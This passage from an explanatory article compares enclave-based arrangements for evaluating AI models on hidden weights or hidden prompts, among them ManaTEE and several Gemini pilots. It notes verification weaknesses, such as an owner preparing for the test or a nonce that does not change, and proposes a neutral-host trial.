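ManaTEE, an open-source framework that TikTok started in 2024, protects only the model. In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi describe a model owner who wants to prove a score to a customer or regulator. Both sides agree on a test script, often from a public benchmark, and the enclave runs it on the hidden model. The signed result includes a nonce and hashes of the model and script. Both sides can read the script, so neither has to worry about hidden scoring code.

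This design is sensible when the questions don't need to be secret. It can't prevent an owner from training on them beforehand, or from running the script on several models and showing only the best result. In Sun and Choi's example, the field meant for the nonce holds a hash of the model, which stays the same from run to run. A verifier should check that the report also contains a fresh random number. Their article explains how the framework works but doesn't report a test between named parties.

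### The cases compared

| Case | Secrets at stake | Host | Main weakness | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | None; the model and data were public | Microsoft, a neutral party | Nobody had anything to lose | Two organisations can agree on a test and run it in an enclave |
| AVERI and Gemini, 2026 | Weights of an older, smaller model; unused prompts | Google, the model's owner | Google also signed the attestation and supplied unread code | An evaluator can keep prompts out of the owner's ordinary logs, if the owner is honest |
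| Singapore's institute and Gemini, 2026 | The same weights; a government body's prompts | Google | The same, with fewer published details | A foreign public body is willing to use this arrangement |
| MedPerf in an enclave, 2026 | Medical-imaging models | Google | Lower stakes than with a frontier model | Enclave testing also works for medical AI |
| ManaTEE | The model only | Whoever runs the framework | The owner can prepare for the test | An owner can prove a score on an agreed test without showing the model |

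No published evaluation has yet tested a rival's frontier model on a machine its owner did not control. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, tested each other's models in 2025, but they did so over APIs. The GLM-5.1 experiment ran a much larger model on a third party's platform, but that model's weights are public. The 2024 rehearsal had a neutral host, but nothing in it was secret. The Gemini pilot did involve secrets, but no neutral party hosted it.

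Combining the two would require no new technology. Google could send the same ageing Flash-Lite model to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, which already offered a confidential H100 in 2024, and AVERI could check the original attestation reports itself. Google might hesitate to put even an old model on a competitor's servers, but it would lose little if something went wrong. A successful run would be the first real evidence that an enclave can protect a developer's weights on another company's servers.
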